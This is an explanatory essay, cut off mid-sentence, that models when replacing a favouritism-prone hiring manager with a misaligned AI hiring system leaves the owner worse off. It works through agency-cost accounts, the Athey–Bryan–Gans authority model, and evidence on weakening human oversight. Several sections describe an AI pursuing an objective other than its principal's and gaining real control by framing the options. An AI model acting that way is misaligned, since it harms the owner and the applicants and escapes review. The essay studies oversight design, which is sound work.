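# When replacing a biased human agent with a misaligned AI agent leaves the principal worse off

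## Delegation, agency costs and what "worse off" means

The principal–agent problem in economics is the difficulty of getting someone who decides on another's behalf to decide as that other person would want. The theory dates from the early 1970s, and much of it concerns firms, where managers run businesses that other people own. It now also applies to organisations that hand a decision to an AI system instead of a person. A common argument for doing so, which the economists Athey, Bryan and Gans have formalised, is that the person has interests of their own. An AI system has no friends to favour and no career to protect, but it may still choose badly for the organisation because its objective may differ from the organisation's in some other way. Whether the replacement helps depends largely on whether the person's bias or the AI system's misalignment does the organisation more harm.

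The example is a small firm whose owner has left hiring to a manager who knows the trade and can tell a good applicant from a weak one. But the manager tends to hire his friends when they apply, even if a stranger would have done the work better. The owner is considering an AI system that would read the applications, score them and send out the offers.

### The terms

The principal, or owner, is the person or organisation on whose behalf someone decides, and whose welfare the comparison measures. The agent is the human or AI system to which the owner delegates the decision. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people engage another person to perform a service for them and delegate some decision-making authority to that person. An AI system is not a person and signs no contract, so calling it an agent stretches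 the definition. This matters little when calculating the owner's loss, which depends on which agent the owner chooses, but it matters more for remedies that work through a contract, such as pay and dismissal.

Decision authority is the right to make the final choice, as opposed to giving advice. Fama and Jensen (1983) hypothesise that organisations as different as partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits all separate proposing and carrying out decisions from approving and monitoring them. In the hiring firm, a system that ranks applicants for the owner to choose from only advises her, while a system that sends out offers has authority. If the owner approves every ranking without reading it, the system decides in practice, even though she formally has the authority.

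Bias is a consistent lean in an agent's choices away from what the principal wants, whether from self-interest or prejudice. A manager who always overrates his friends is biased, but random mistakes in judging applicants show a lack of skill. Misalignment is a difference between the principal's objective and the AI system's. The system's objective here means the target that best explains its choices, without implying that the system has wishes or motives. If the owner wants people who do good work but the hiring system selects for applicants who will stay two years, the system is misaligned because its objective is incomplete.

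Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe delegation to an AI agent as a principal–agent problem "without divergent interests", which would distinguish it from delegation to a biased human. They attribute the loss to gaps in specification, in information and in what the principal can see of the agent's actions. They conclude that the principal should reduce it by placing human approval well and narrowing the agent's authority, rather than by aligning incentives. Their advice seems right, since a bonus will not change how a hiring system scores applicants. Whether the problem is described as one of divergent interests matters less, because the owner loses just as much when a good applicant is turned away, whether or not anyone had an interest in rejecting them.

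The owner cannot simply pick a faithful agent and check its work, because she faces the two information problems around which Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025) organise their review of the field, *Agency Theory*. The first is hidden information. Before appointing a manager, the owner cannot tell how a candidate will behave when a friend applies for a job. The second is hidden action. After the appointment, she sees whom the manager hired but knows little about whom he passed over. Measures such as trial periods or audits can reduce either problem at a cost, but even the best contract normally gets the principal less than she could get with full information. Both problems also apply to the AI system, since the owner cannot learn its objective from the sales brochure and, once it is running, meets only the people it selected.

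### What an agent costs

Jensen and Meckling divided agency costs into three parts.

Monitoring expenditure is what the principal spends to control the agent's behavior. They used "monitoring" broadly, to cover budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as observation. For example, the owner might pay an outside recruiter to re-interview one new hire in ten.

Bonding expenditure is what the agent spends to reassure the principal. The manager might promise to stand aside whenever a friend applies, and pay for a colleague's time to cover those cases. Jensen and Meckling's examples include a guarantee to have the accounts audited and contractual limits on the manager's powers. They point out that such limits also stop the manager from taking some good opportunities. For example, a manager who stands aside cannot hire a friend who is the best applicant.

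Residual loss is the money value of the divergence that remains after both parties have taken the precautions worth taking. Here the owner loses $8,000 a year, because the friend got the post and the stranger would have produced that much more.

The mechanism behind the loss closely fits the hiring manager's case. Jensen and Meckling list buying inputs from friends among the benefits that managers enjoy at a firm's expense. A manager who owns the whole firm gives up a dollar of his own wealth for every dollar he spends on such benefits. If he owns 95 percent of the shares, he gives up only 95 cents, so he spends a little more on them. A salaried hiring manager with no shares gives up nothing directly, so any restraint has to come from monitoring, fear for his job or his own scruples.

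Monitoring reduces the loss, but in Jensen and Meckling's model each additional dollar spent on it achieves less than the one before. Suppose unchecked favouritism would cost the firm $40,000 a year, and $5,000 of spot checks would cut that to $30,000. If another $5,000 of checks would save only $3,000 more, the owner does better to stop at the first $5,000 and accept the remaining $30,000 loss. A residual loss is therefore not in itself evidence that she has supervised the manager badly, and a fair comparison of two agents assumes that each is monitored at the level that is best for her.

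An AI agent's costs fall into the same categories, although someone else may pay them. Software cannot put up a bond, but its vendor can offer a warranty or commission an independent audit. For the owner, all of these are safeguards, and the cost of repair belongs with them, whether that means dismissing and replacing a bad hire or correcting the system.

### An account with three options

Agency costs alone do not settle the choice, because agents also differ in what they contribute. A simple account puts the two sides together. Let S stand for what the agent's information and skill add each year, after its pay or licence fee, compared with what the owner would achieve by doing the hiring herself. Let L stand for the loss from choices that diverge from what she wants, and M for what she spends on monitoring, other safeguards and repair. The net value of delegating is then

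N = S − L − M.

The owner's own hiring is the zero point, with the value of her time already counted. The figures below are invented.

| Who decides | S: information and skill | L: divergent choices | M: monitoring and repair | N: net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | $100,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 | $65,000 |
| AI system | $120,000 | $70,000 | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| Owner alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

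On these numbers the AI system is the more skilled agent and still the worse choice. Replacing the manager with it costs the owner $30,000 a year. In general the replacement leaves her worse off when the AI's extra agency cost exceeds its extra skill:

Replacing the human agent with the AI agent leaves the principal worse off when (L for the AI + M for the AI) − (L for the human + M for the human) > S for the AI − S for the human.

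The third row matters because an AI can be worse than the human and still better than no delegation. If the manager resigned and the owner could not replace him, she would be $35,000 better off installing the AI than doing the hiring herself. With the other figures held fixed, the AI ranks between the other two options when its divergence loss is between $40,000 and $105,000. Below that range, the AI is the best of the three. Above it, the AI is the worst, the manager is still the best, and an owner who had lost him should do the hiring herself.

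An AI can also be better than the manager it replaces but worse than no agent. If the manager's favouritism and the AI's divergent choices each cost $110,000, the manager's net value would be minus $15,000 and the AI's minus $5,000. Someone who compared only the two agents would see the $10,000 improvement but miss that the principal would be better off with neither.

Jensen and Meckling gave the general reason for keeping all the feasible options in view. People accept agency costs only when the benefits of the relationship outweigh them, and a positive cost shows inefficiency only against a world in which agents obey for free. They borrowed the name "Nirvana" analysis for judging a real arrangement by that standard. The warning applies to both sides of the argument about AI. A biased manager does not prove the case for replacing him, and neither does a misaligned system prove the case for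 keeping him. (One entry in the account is hard to fill in for an AI. When the system turns away a strong applicant, the owner may be unable to tell whether it lacked information, which lowers S, or had the wrong target, which raises L. The total is the same either way, but the repair is different.)

### The substitution inequality

A recent paper condenses the choice between a person and a machine into one line. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model an organisation that assigns each task to whichever agent has the lowest cost after an adjustment for risk. Write C for the cost of the human, which can include supervision and coordination as well as pay, and R for the risk of relying on that person, expressed in money. C′ and R′ are the same quantities for the AI, and λ is the weight that the organisation puts on risk. Replacing the human lowers total cost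 if and only if

C′ + λR′ < C + λR.

When the AI is the cheaper of the two before risk comes in, the condition for failure is easier to read the other way round:

λ(R′ − R) ≥ C − C′.

In words, a cheaper AI fails to lower total cost when its weighted extra risk is at least as large as the saving.

Banerjee and Singh's worked example is an imaginary professional services firm where an analyst costs $94,000 a year and an AI system about $11,000. The risk terms are $5,000 for the analyst and $20,000 for the AI. Weighted by a λ of 1.5, the extra risk comes to $22,500, while the saving is about $83,000, so the AI is the better choice by a wide margin. It remains the better choice in a setting with heavier regulation, which raises its risk term to $37,000. The analyst would become the better choice only if the AI's risk term rose above roughly $60,000, about three times the starting figure.

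How reassuring that margin is depends on where the $20,000 came from. Banerjee and Singh tie the pay figures to wage data but offer the two risk amounts only as representative levels. In the basic version of the model, the whole task goes to the cheapest agent, so an error in R′ has no effect unless it changes which agent is cheapest, in which case the whole task goes to a different agent.

The inequality needs two adjustments to fit the hiring firm. First, Banerjee and Singh define the value of a completed task as V = B − C − λR, where B is the benefit from doing it successfully, and they hold B fixed whoever does the task. The manager and the AI system differ in skill and therefore in benefit, so the condition for failure becomes λ(R′ − R) ≥ (C − C′) + (B′ − B). If the AI system judges applicants better than the manager does, it can carry more risk before replacing the manager leaves the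 owner worse off. Second, the owner can be added as another candidate, with her own cost and risk, which restores the third option of doing the task herself.

The risk term is a harder problem. Banerjee and Singh divide the AI's risk into reliability, compliance and reputation, and they take the amounts as given, though they list as a limitation that firms can in practice invest to reduce these risks. None of the three components refers to the objective the system pursues. One reason they give for expecting AI to be cheaper to coordinate is that AI agents do not distort information strategically, which comes close to assuming that the problem the owner is worried about does not exist. Misalignment can enter this inequality only through R′, and its size will depend on how far the system's objective departs from the owner's, what the system is able to do, how many decisions repeat the same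 mistake and how long she takes to notice.

### Whose loss counts

A manager who hires a friend over a more productive stranger harms at least two parties. The owner loses the extra output the stranger would have produced, and the stranger loses a job. Only the owner's loss is a loss to the principal. The stranger's loss is an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the arrangement. Darapaneni and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents by treating the authority to act as a right whose side effects fall on third parties.

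An agent can harm other people without any loss to the principal. Suppose the system rejects applicants who seem likely to take parental leave, and this saves the firm money. If the owner cares only about profit, the system is well aligned with her, but the rejected applicants have a serious grievance. Some of the harm may also become a loss to her through a lawsuit or a damaged reputation, which Banerjee and Singh's compliance and reputation terms cover, but the rest will not. In what follows, "worse off" therefore means worse for the principal unless the text names harm to others.

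## A model that favours AI authority, and the error that reverses it

Banerjee and Singh's inequality has no term for the difference between an agent's interests and the owner's. That difference is central to the model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020). In the model, an organisation can give the final decision either to a person who knows the work but has his own preferences, or to an AI system that chooses the organisation's preferred option whenever it can identify it. One example of such a person is a hiring manager who may want to discriminate by race or gender. The model favours the AI in many cases, and where it favours the person, the reason is the person's effort rather than a fault in the AI's objective. Athey and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that it is hard to give an AI the correct objective,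 but their basic model assumes the AI already has it.

### Formal and real authority

The model adapts an older model of hierarchies within organisations from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Different people can hold the two when one knows more than the other. For example, a boss may have the right to reject any proposal from her subordinate. But if she knows too little to find a better one, and his aims overlap enough with hers, she does best to approve what he proposes, which gives him real authority without the formal right.

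According to Aghion and Tirole, a principal who also gives up the formal right to decide gains in two ways but loses control over the agent's choices. The agent has more reason to gather information, since nobody can overrule him, and he may accept lower pay for a job in which he decides things he cares about. Neither gain applies to the AI system in the version by Athey and colleagues, because it gets its information without effort and needs no inducement to take the job. AI authority instead helps the owner because the manager can no longer override the AI when its choice suits her better than his.

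### The projects and the payoffs

The organisation can carry out one project or none. In the hiring firm, each project is an applicant, and "none" means leaving the post empty, which is worth nothing to anybody. Some applicants would do so much damage that neither the owner nor the manager would pick an applicant at random. Two others are worth hiring.

| Choice | Worth to the owner | Worth to the manager |
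|---|---|---|
| Owner's favourite (a stranger) | B | βb |
| Manager's favourite (a friend) | αB | b |
| A damaging applicant | −K_P | −K_H |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

The parameters α and β, both above 0 and at most 1, measure congruence. When the manager picks his own favourite, the owner receives a share α of her best payoff. When the owner's favourite gets the post, the manager receives a share β of his best payoff. If the stranger is worth B = $20,000 a year to the firm and the friend $12,000, then α is 0.6 and hiring the friend costs the owner $8,000 a year, as in the earlier example.

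At the start nobody knows what any applicant is worth, and even a friend may be one of the damaging ones. The manager chooses a level of effort e between 0 and 1, and with probability e he learns what each applicant is worth to him and to the firm. Effort costs him g(e), which rises more and more steeply as e increases. The AI system obtains the same information with probability E, its capability, at no extra cost. The manager knows E.

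The owner first gives the final decision to either the manager or the AI system. The manager then chooses how hard to work. Whichever of the two was not given the decision reports its findings in a form the other can verify, and the other then decides.

If the AI system decides, it selects the stranger whenever it has identified her, and otherwise it accepts the manager's proposal if he has one. If the manager decides, he hires his favourite whenever he has done the work to identify him, and otherwise he takes the AI's suggestion. The owner can therefore expect

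AI authority: EB + (1 − E)eαB

Human authority: eαB + (1 − e)EB.

The two arrangements lead to different hires only when both the manager and the system find the answer, which happens with probability eE. In those cases the system picks the applicant worth B and the manager picks the one worth αB. If effort is the same either way, the owner gains eE(1 − α)B from AI authority. With e = 0.7, E = 0.9, α = 0.6 and B = $20,000, that comes to $5,040 a year.

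### Why the manager's effort falls

Effort is usually not the same either way. When the manager has the final decision, his own payoff is eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e). Learning the answer brings him b, but he gives up the Eβb that he could have expected from the AI's suggestion. He works up to the point where the net gain from a little more effort equals its cost:

(1 − Eβ)b = g′(e_H).

Here e_H is his effort under human authority, and g′ is the cost of a little more of it. When the AI system has the final decision, his work matters only if the system finds nothing, so the condition becomes

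(1 − E)b = g′(e_AI).

Because β is at most 1, the left side of the first equation is at least as large as the left side of the second, so the manager works at least as hard when he decides as when the AI does. Athey and colleagues describe a person working with an AI that makes the decisions as tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". A more capable AI reduces the manager's effort in both cases.

If E is at least α, this extra effort cannot make human authority better for the owner than AI authority. Under human authority she gets αB when the manager knows the answer and EB, on average, when he does not. Her expected payoff is a weighted average of the two, so it cannot exceed EB. AI authority gives her EB plus whatever the manager contributes when the system fails. A manager with α = 0.6 is therefore a worse choice than any aligned system with a capability of 0.6 or more, even if he would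 have learned the value of every applicant. Aghion and Tirole made the same point in a footnote about a well-informed boss. If E is at least α, she would rather the agent knew nothing, so she might as well keep the decision.

### An aligned AI that should not decide

Human authority can leave the principal better off than AI authority when α is larger than E. One example is E = 0.5, α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and b = 1, with an effort cost of e²/2, so g′(e) = e.

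If the AI system decides, the manager sets his effort at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The owner gets 0.5B from the system's choices and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9B from the manager's proposals when the system finds nothing, a total of 0.725B. If the manager decides, his effort rises to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The owner then gets 0.75 × 0.9B from his choices and 0.25 × 0.5B from the system's suggestions, a total of 0.80B. She therefore does better when the manager decides, even though he favours his friends and the AI serves her perfectly whenever it finds anything.

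In this example she would do better still without the AI system, because the manager would then raise his effort to 1 and deliver 0.9B. That result partly reflects the simple cost function, which lets him reach certainty at a finite cost, something the general model rules out. If b is 0.8 instead of 1, the manager alone delivers 0.72B, AI authority delivers 0.68B, and the manager with the AI advising him delivers the most, 0.74B.

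The payoffs also give the general condition. When E is below α, AI authority is at least as good for the owner if and only if

(1 − E)/(1 − E/α) ≥ e_H/e_AI.

The left side rises as the manager becomes less congruent with the owner, and the right side measures how much harder he works when he has the decision. For the cost function e²/2 the condition becomes

(1 − E)² ≥ (1 − Eβ)(1 − E/α).

In the example, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is about 0.33, so the manager should decide. The January 2020 working paper by Athey and colleagues gives a different condition for this cost function, 1 ≥ αβ. Since neither parameter can exceed 1, that condition always holds, and it would make AI authority the right choice in the example too. The effort ratio appears to be inverted at that step. The working paper has (1 − E)/(1 − Eβ), but its own effort conditions give (1 − Eβ)/(1 − E). The payoffs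 and the general condition do not depend on that step.

### Four types of AI

A better AI can reduce human effort, so Athey and colleagues ask both who should decide and how good an AI the organisation should want. They use the answers to distinguish four types of AI.

A replacement AI is capable and unbiased enough to have authority over the decision, and the organisation trains it so that it can eventually replace the person. An augmentation AI advises a well-aligned person whose effort hardly responds to it, so any improvement in the AI is worth having. An unreliable AI has authority over the decision, but the organisation keeps its capability below what is technically possible so that people keep looking for what it misses. An antagonistic AI advises a person who would otherwise put in less effort. The organisation biases it towards projects the person especially dislikes, so that they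 work harder to avoid getting them.

As the numbers above show, an unreliable AI can be better for the owner than a more reliable one. With α = 0.9, b = 1 and the AI in charge, the owner's payoff falls from 0.9B to about 0.72B as E rises from 0 to 0.44. It returns to 0.9B only when E reaches about 0.89. If the best AI she could buy had E = 0.8, she would get about 0.84B and be worse off for buying it, even though it shares her objective exactly. This cannot happen when the manager's α is low enough, because his effort is then worth little to her.

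Athey and colleagues offer no data on how strongly real people respond, and they leave out what happens after the choice. A manager has to train and supervise whoever gets the job, and may put less effort into a stranger whom a machine selected. Itoh and Morita (2025) add this stage in *The Allocation of Decision Authority Revisited*, where the agent exerts effort both to gather information and to carry out the chosen project.

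### Human effort beside an accurate AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the effort effect on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 résumés and decided whom to interview for a software engineering job. He randomly assigned them a perfect AI, a high-performing AI, a lower-performing AI or no AI, and they knew which they had. The recruiters had to judge only mathematical ability. The résumés drew on OECD data that included a measure of this ability for each person, so he could score every decision against a known answer.

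Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, spent less time on the résumés, and more often accepted the recommendation automatically. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. The experiment supports the prediction that effort falls as E rises, but it does not test whether effort falls further when the AI decides, because all the recruiters kept the final decision.

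An organisation may not need to choose one decision-maker for every case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that people reduce their effort when an AI prediction is confident. The best policy in their study lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and sends the uncertain ones to people along with its prediction, although showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. For the hiring firm, dividing cases this way seems more practical than deliberately making the AI worse, but it does not protect against a system that is confident while pursuing the wrong objective.

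People can also use an AI badly without putting in less effort. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person who treats the AI's advice as new evidence even though it partly repeats what he already knows. He therefore counts the shared evidence twice, and in some cases a weak AI's advice makes his decisions worse.

Athey and colleagues leave pay out of their model. A bonus for accuracy could restore the manager's effort, but it becomes very expensive as the AI improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study a worker who reviews an AI's output and is paid according to whether the final answer is right. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, the worker catches an error with probability e, and his effort costs him e²/2. If he receives a reward of R for each correct answer, he chooses e =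 pR, because his checking changes the result only when the AI has made a mistake. To keep e at 0.5, the employer must pay R = 5 when the AI is wrong one time in ten and R = 50 when it is wrong one time in a hundred.

Yin and colleagues prove that this also holds beyond simple bonuses. With a linear payment scheme and a risk-neutral worker, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate schemes may slow the growth, but if the payment depends only on accuracy, it still increases without limit as p approaches zero. Bastani and Cachon found a version of the problem earlier. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their work and lists the ways an organisation might respond, including relying on the AI entirely and accepting occasional failures.

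Yin and colleagues propose planting errors as a remedy. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small, random share of tasks whose correct answers she already knows, and she pays the worker a bonus for each one he corrects. If 5 percent of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, the worker in the example again chooses e = 0.5, however accurate the AI is. The bonuses average only 0.25 per task. The owner of the hiring firm could add a few applications with scores she knows to be wrong. This works only if the manager cannot tell them from the others and the owner knows the right answer, which is harder to know for an applicant than for a labelled image.

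AI can also raise the wage needed to get careful work from a human. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, argue that AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. In their model, careful work always succeeds, minimal effort succeeds with probability q, and the worker is paid only for success. The lowest wage at which he will choose careful work is the difference between the costs of the two kinds of effort, divided by 1 − q. Suppose careful work costs the worker 10, minimal effort costs 6, and q is 0.6. The wage must then be at least 10. If AI cuts the two costs to 9 and 3, the wage must rise to 15, even though both kinds of work have become easier. Some firms will then settle for minimal effort. A manager may therefore have a higher agency cost when working with an AI than he had before, so an owner deciding whether to remove him should not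 assume that his record without the AI shows what he would contribute alongside it.

### A biased human who knows something the algorithm does not

The owner has a separate reason to leave decisions with a biased manager if the manager has private information. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) considers a principal who can either act on an algorithm's prediction or pass the decision to a person who knows more but has different standards.

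Suppose the owner wants to hire anyone who has more than a 50 percent chance of doing well, while the manager hires a stranger only above 70 percent. Xu calls the range between the two thresholds the disagreement interval. The algorithm estimates that a stranger has a 60 percent chance, so the owner acting alone would hire her. If the manager's interview is right 80 percent of the time, it will move the estimate up to about 86 percent or down to about 27 percent. The owner would agree with his decision in both cases, so she should let him make it. If the interview is right only 55 percent of the time, the estimate moves to about 65 or 55 percent. Both estimates are within the disagreement interval, so he will reject the applicant whatever he learns, even though the owner would hire her.

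Xu proves that this test holds whenever there are two possible states, two actions and two possible findings. Delegation makes the principal strictly better off if and only if the agent's possible estimates fall on opposite sides of the disagreement interval. A wider interval never helps her. A rule requiring a human to make every decision can therefore leave her worse off than acting on the prediction alone. The most accurate algorithm is also not always the best one for her to provide, because the manager sees its prediction too, and a less informative prediction can lead him to choose what she wants.

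In Xu's model, only the human is misaligned, because the principal designs the algorithm. But the test doesn't require the agent to be human, so an AI with its own information and threshold would have to pass it too. The difficulty is that Xu's principal knows the agent's threshold, and the owner of an AI system may not.

### When the AI picks the wrong applicant

Athey and colleagues also consider a biased AI. When this system finds an answer, it recommends the owner's favourite with probability μ. Otherwise it recommends an applicant worth ᾱB to her, where ᾱ is no higher than α. The average value of its recommendations, as a share of B, is

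m = μ + (1 − μ)ᾱ.

Replacing E with Em in the two payoffs, except where it stands for the chance that the system finds nothing, gives

AI authority: EmB + (1 − E)eαB

Human authority: eαB + (1 − e)EmB.

If effort is the same under both, AI authority minus human authority is

eE(m − α)B.

The case for AI authority therefore reverses when m falls below α. As before, who has the final decision matters only when both the system and the manager have an answer, and the owner then compares the average worth of the system's pick with the worth of the manager's. Capability affects the size of the difference but not its sign, so when m is low, a system that finds an answer 99 percent of the time does more damage than one that often finds nothing.

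Allowing effort to differ strengthens the case for giving the manager authority. He works at least as hard when he makes the decision, and when m is below α the owner benefits from any extra work. So human authority is better whenever m is below α, and may be better even when m is somewhat above α.

If the AI's mistakes are merely useless, with ᾱ = 0, then m equals μ. If effort is the same under both arrangements, a manager with α = 0.6 is the better choice only when the AI is wrong more than 40 percent of the time. His extra effort when he has the decision can lower that threshold, but with E = 0.9 it cannot fall below one third, because at or below that error rate the AI's recommendations are worth at least αB on average, even counting the cases where it finds nothing. Few owners would consider buying a system that errs so often. The model seems so favourable to AI authority because the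 manager's bias reduces the owner's payoff whenever he has an answer, while the AI's errors are rare and none reduces her payoff by more than B.

### Losses larger than the best hire is worth

The result changes if a mistake can harm the owner far more than a good decision benefits her. In the model by Athey and colleagues, reports are verifiable, so an owner who saw that a recommendation would harm her could leave the post empty. Letting ᾱ fall below zero and hiding this from the owner is therefore an extension of their model rather than a result of it.

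With μ = 0.95 and α = 0.6, the system picks the right applicant 19 times out of 20 when it finds an answer. For m to fall below α,

0.95 + 0.05ᾱ < 0.6,

which requires ᾱ below −7. In the hiring firm, where B is $20,000, the bad appointment has to cost more than $140,000. A clerk who was likely to steal from the firm might do that, although an ordinary poor hire would not. The threshold depends heavily on how often the system errs. At μ = 0.8 it is only −1, so a loss of $20,000 is enough. At μ = 0.99 it is −39, or $780,000.

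These thresholds assume equal effort, and they apply when the manager and the AI both stay and the owner decides which of them has the final word. Replacing the manager altogether is a different comparison. The AI alone gives the owner EmB and the manager alone gives her eαB, so the replacement leaves her worse off when

m < eα/E.

With E = 0.9 and e = 0.7, the right side is about 0.47, and ᾱ has to be below about −9.7, a loss of roughly $193,000. The required loss is larger because the AI finds an answer more often than the manager does, which is an advantage when neither is there to help the other.

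The table gives the owner's expected yearly payoff under each arrangement, with the same numbers and with effort fixed at 0.7 throughout.

| Arrangement | Useless mistakes (ᾱ = 0) | Costly mistakes (ᾱ = −10) |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides, manager assists | $17,940 | $8,940 |
| Manager decides, AI advises | $13,530 | $10,830 |
| AI alone | $17,100 | $8,100 |
| Manager alone | $8,400 | $8,400 |

An owner who believes the first column describes her firm will give the AI authority, and may well dismiss the manager, whose presence adds only $840 a year. If the second column is correct instead, she has moved from the best arrangement to the worst. The AI is assumed to be equally accurate in both columns, so knowing its accuracy would not tell her which one applies. She would need to know how much its mistakes cost, which depends on why it makes them.

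In the second column, the manager is useful even though he still favours his friends. When he has done his own work, he ignores the AI's recommendation and so avoids its occasional disasters. In the 30 percent of cases where he has learned nothing, he passes the recommendation on and gives no protection.

Aghion and Tirole considered a similar danger from a human agent when a referee asked what would happen if one available project was good for the agent and bad for the principal. They replied that the principal would forbid the project in advance if everyone knew its payoffs, or keep a right of veto if the payoffs became known only later. Both remedies require somebody to recognise the harmful project before it goes ahead.

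An owner who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones gains little from keeping the final approval. At ᾱ = −10 the value of m is still 0.45, so she does better to approve every recommendation than to leave every post empty. This remains true until ᾱ reaches −19. The system then has real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, even if the firm's rules leave the decision to her. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes how a system can acquire real authority even when managers review what they approve, if it draws up the list of options and frames the trade-offs between them. The managers still keep the formal right to approve. In the hiring firm, an owner who chooses carefully among the five applicants the system shows her has no say over the ones it left out.

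## What biased human agents cost and what limits the cost

The $8,000 that the hiring manager's favouritism costs the owner is invented. Real costs are hard to measure because a principal seldom sees what a loyal agent would have done instead. Economists have found a few settings where they can make that comparison, and fraud investigators keep records of the worst cases.

### Estate agents and their own houses

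Estate agents sell houses for clients and sometimes sell their own. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008), Levitt and Syverson studied nearly 100,000 sales in suburban Chicago, including about 3,300 in which the agent owned the house. After they controlled for many housing characteristics, the agents' own houses sold for 3.7 percent more than their clients' houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

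The commission explains why. A seller's agent split it with the buyer's side and his own firm, and typically kept about 1.5 percent of the sale price. On a $300,000 house, holding out for another 3.7 percent would add $11,100 to the price, of which the agent would keep about $167. To earn that, he would have to keep showing the house for another week or more, so he has a reason to tell the client to accept the offer in hand. Jensen and Meckling's mechanism applies here too, except that the agent keeps 1.5 percent of the extra money instead of 95 percent.

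Levitt and Syverson found a larger gap where agents had a larger information advantage. This fits self-interested advice better than the alternative explanations, that agents own better houses in ways the data don't record or that they can wait longer to sell. Han and Hong (2020) cite an earlier study, by Rutherford, Springer and Yavas, that found the same pattern.

A loss of 3.7 percent on the price can be a much larger share of the client's gain from selling. The congruence parameter α from the model by Athey and colleagues reflects that larger share because it depends on what the principal would have had without a sale. Suppose the client would rather keep the house than sell it for less than $280,000. Selling at $300,000 gains her $20,000, while selling at $311,100 would have gained her $31,100. Ignoring the cost of waiting, α is 20,000/31,100, or about 0.64.

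### Fraud at work

Some agents steal from their employers. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about such fraud. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and the typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

The median understates an owner's expected loss because some cases are very large. One in five cost at least $1 million, and the average was $1,457,000 even after ACFE limited the most extreme values. If an employee has a 1 percent chance of committing a fraud in a given year, the expected annual cost is $1,040 using the median and $14,570 using the average.

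Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Over half of the tips came from employees, and almost a third from customers and suppliers. Frauds discovered within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years.

For these figures, ACFE asked each examiner for the single largest case he or she had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted only completed investigations with an identified culprit. Asking for the largest case raises the reported losses. Leaving out undetected fraud probably makes the time to discovery look too short, because the best-hidden schemes are missing. The sample contains no honest employees, so it can't show how likely an employee is to commit fraud. The examiners' estimate that organisations lose 5 percent of revenue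 to fraud is an opinion rather than a measurement. Most managers who hire a friend are also missing from the sample, because they are never investigated for fraud.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

The evidence on hiring is more direct. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was a serious problem, with the median worker leaving after 99 days. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they preferred. Workers hired after a location introduced the test stayed about 25 percent longer.

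Hoffman and colleagues then looked at how often each of 445 managers overruled the test, for instance by hiring a yellow applicant over a green one. If managers did this only when they knew something the test had missed, those who did it more often should have hired better workers. Instead, among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose rate of overruling the test was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed in the job for about 6 percent less time.

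In the six firms that also recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that those managers' hires were productive enough to make up for their shorter stays.

The study can't distinguish a manager who favours his friends from one who overrates his own interviews, although both cost the owner money. It also has no record of job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned him down looks as if he had ignored the test. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes this problem less likely. Taking the final decision away from randomly chosen managers would have been a more direct test. The workers worked alone on simple tasks, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs.

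### Outcomes that nobody observes

Any comparison between a person and an algorithm faces the selective-labels problem. Outcomes, or labels, exist only for the people the decision-maker selected. Suppose the manager hires 40 of 100 applicants, and the AI system would have replaced ten of them with people he rejected. The owner can see how the manager's ten did, but not how the system's ten would have done. She can't safely assume that they would have performed like hired applicants with the same score, because the manager may have rejected them for something he noticed in the interview.

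Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the applicants managers hired first with green applicants they had passed over who started work at the same location in a later month. The green applicants stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellow applicants hired before them, though that estimate is imprecise, and roughly 14 percent longer than the red applicants hired before them.

The best-known evidence against human discretion comes from bail hearings, where an American judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail until trial. Only released defendants can miss a court date, so the data don't show whether jailed defendants would have missed theirs. To work around this, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the fact that New York City assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants (*Human Decisions and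 Machine Predictions*, 2018).

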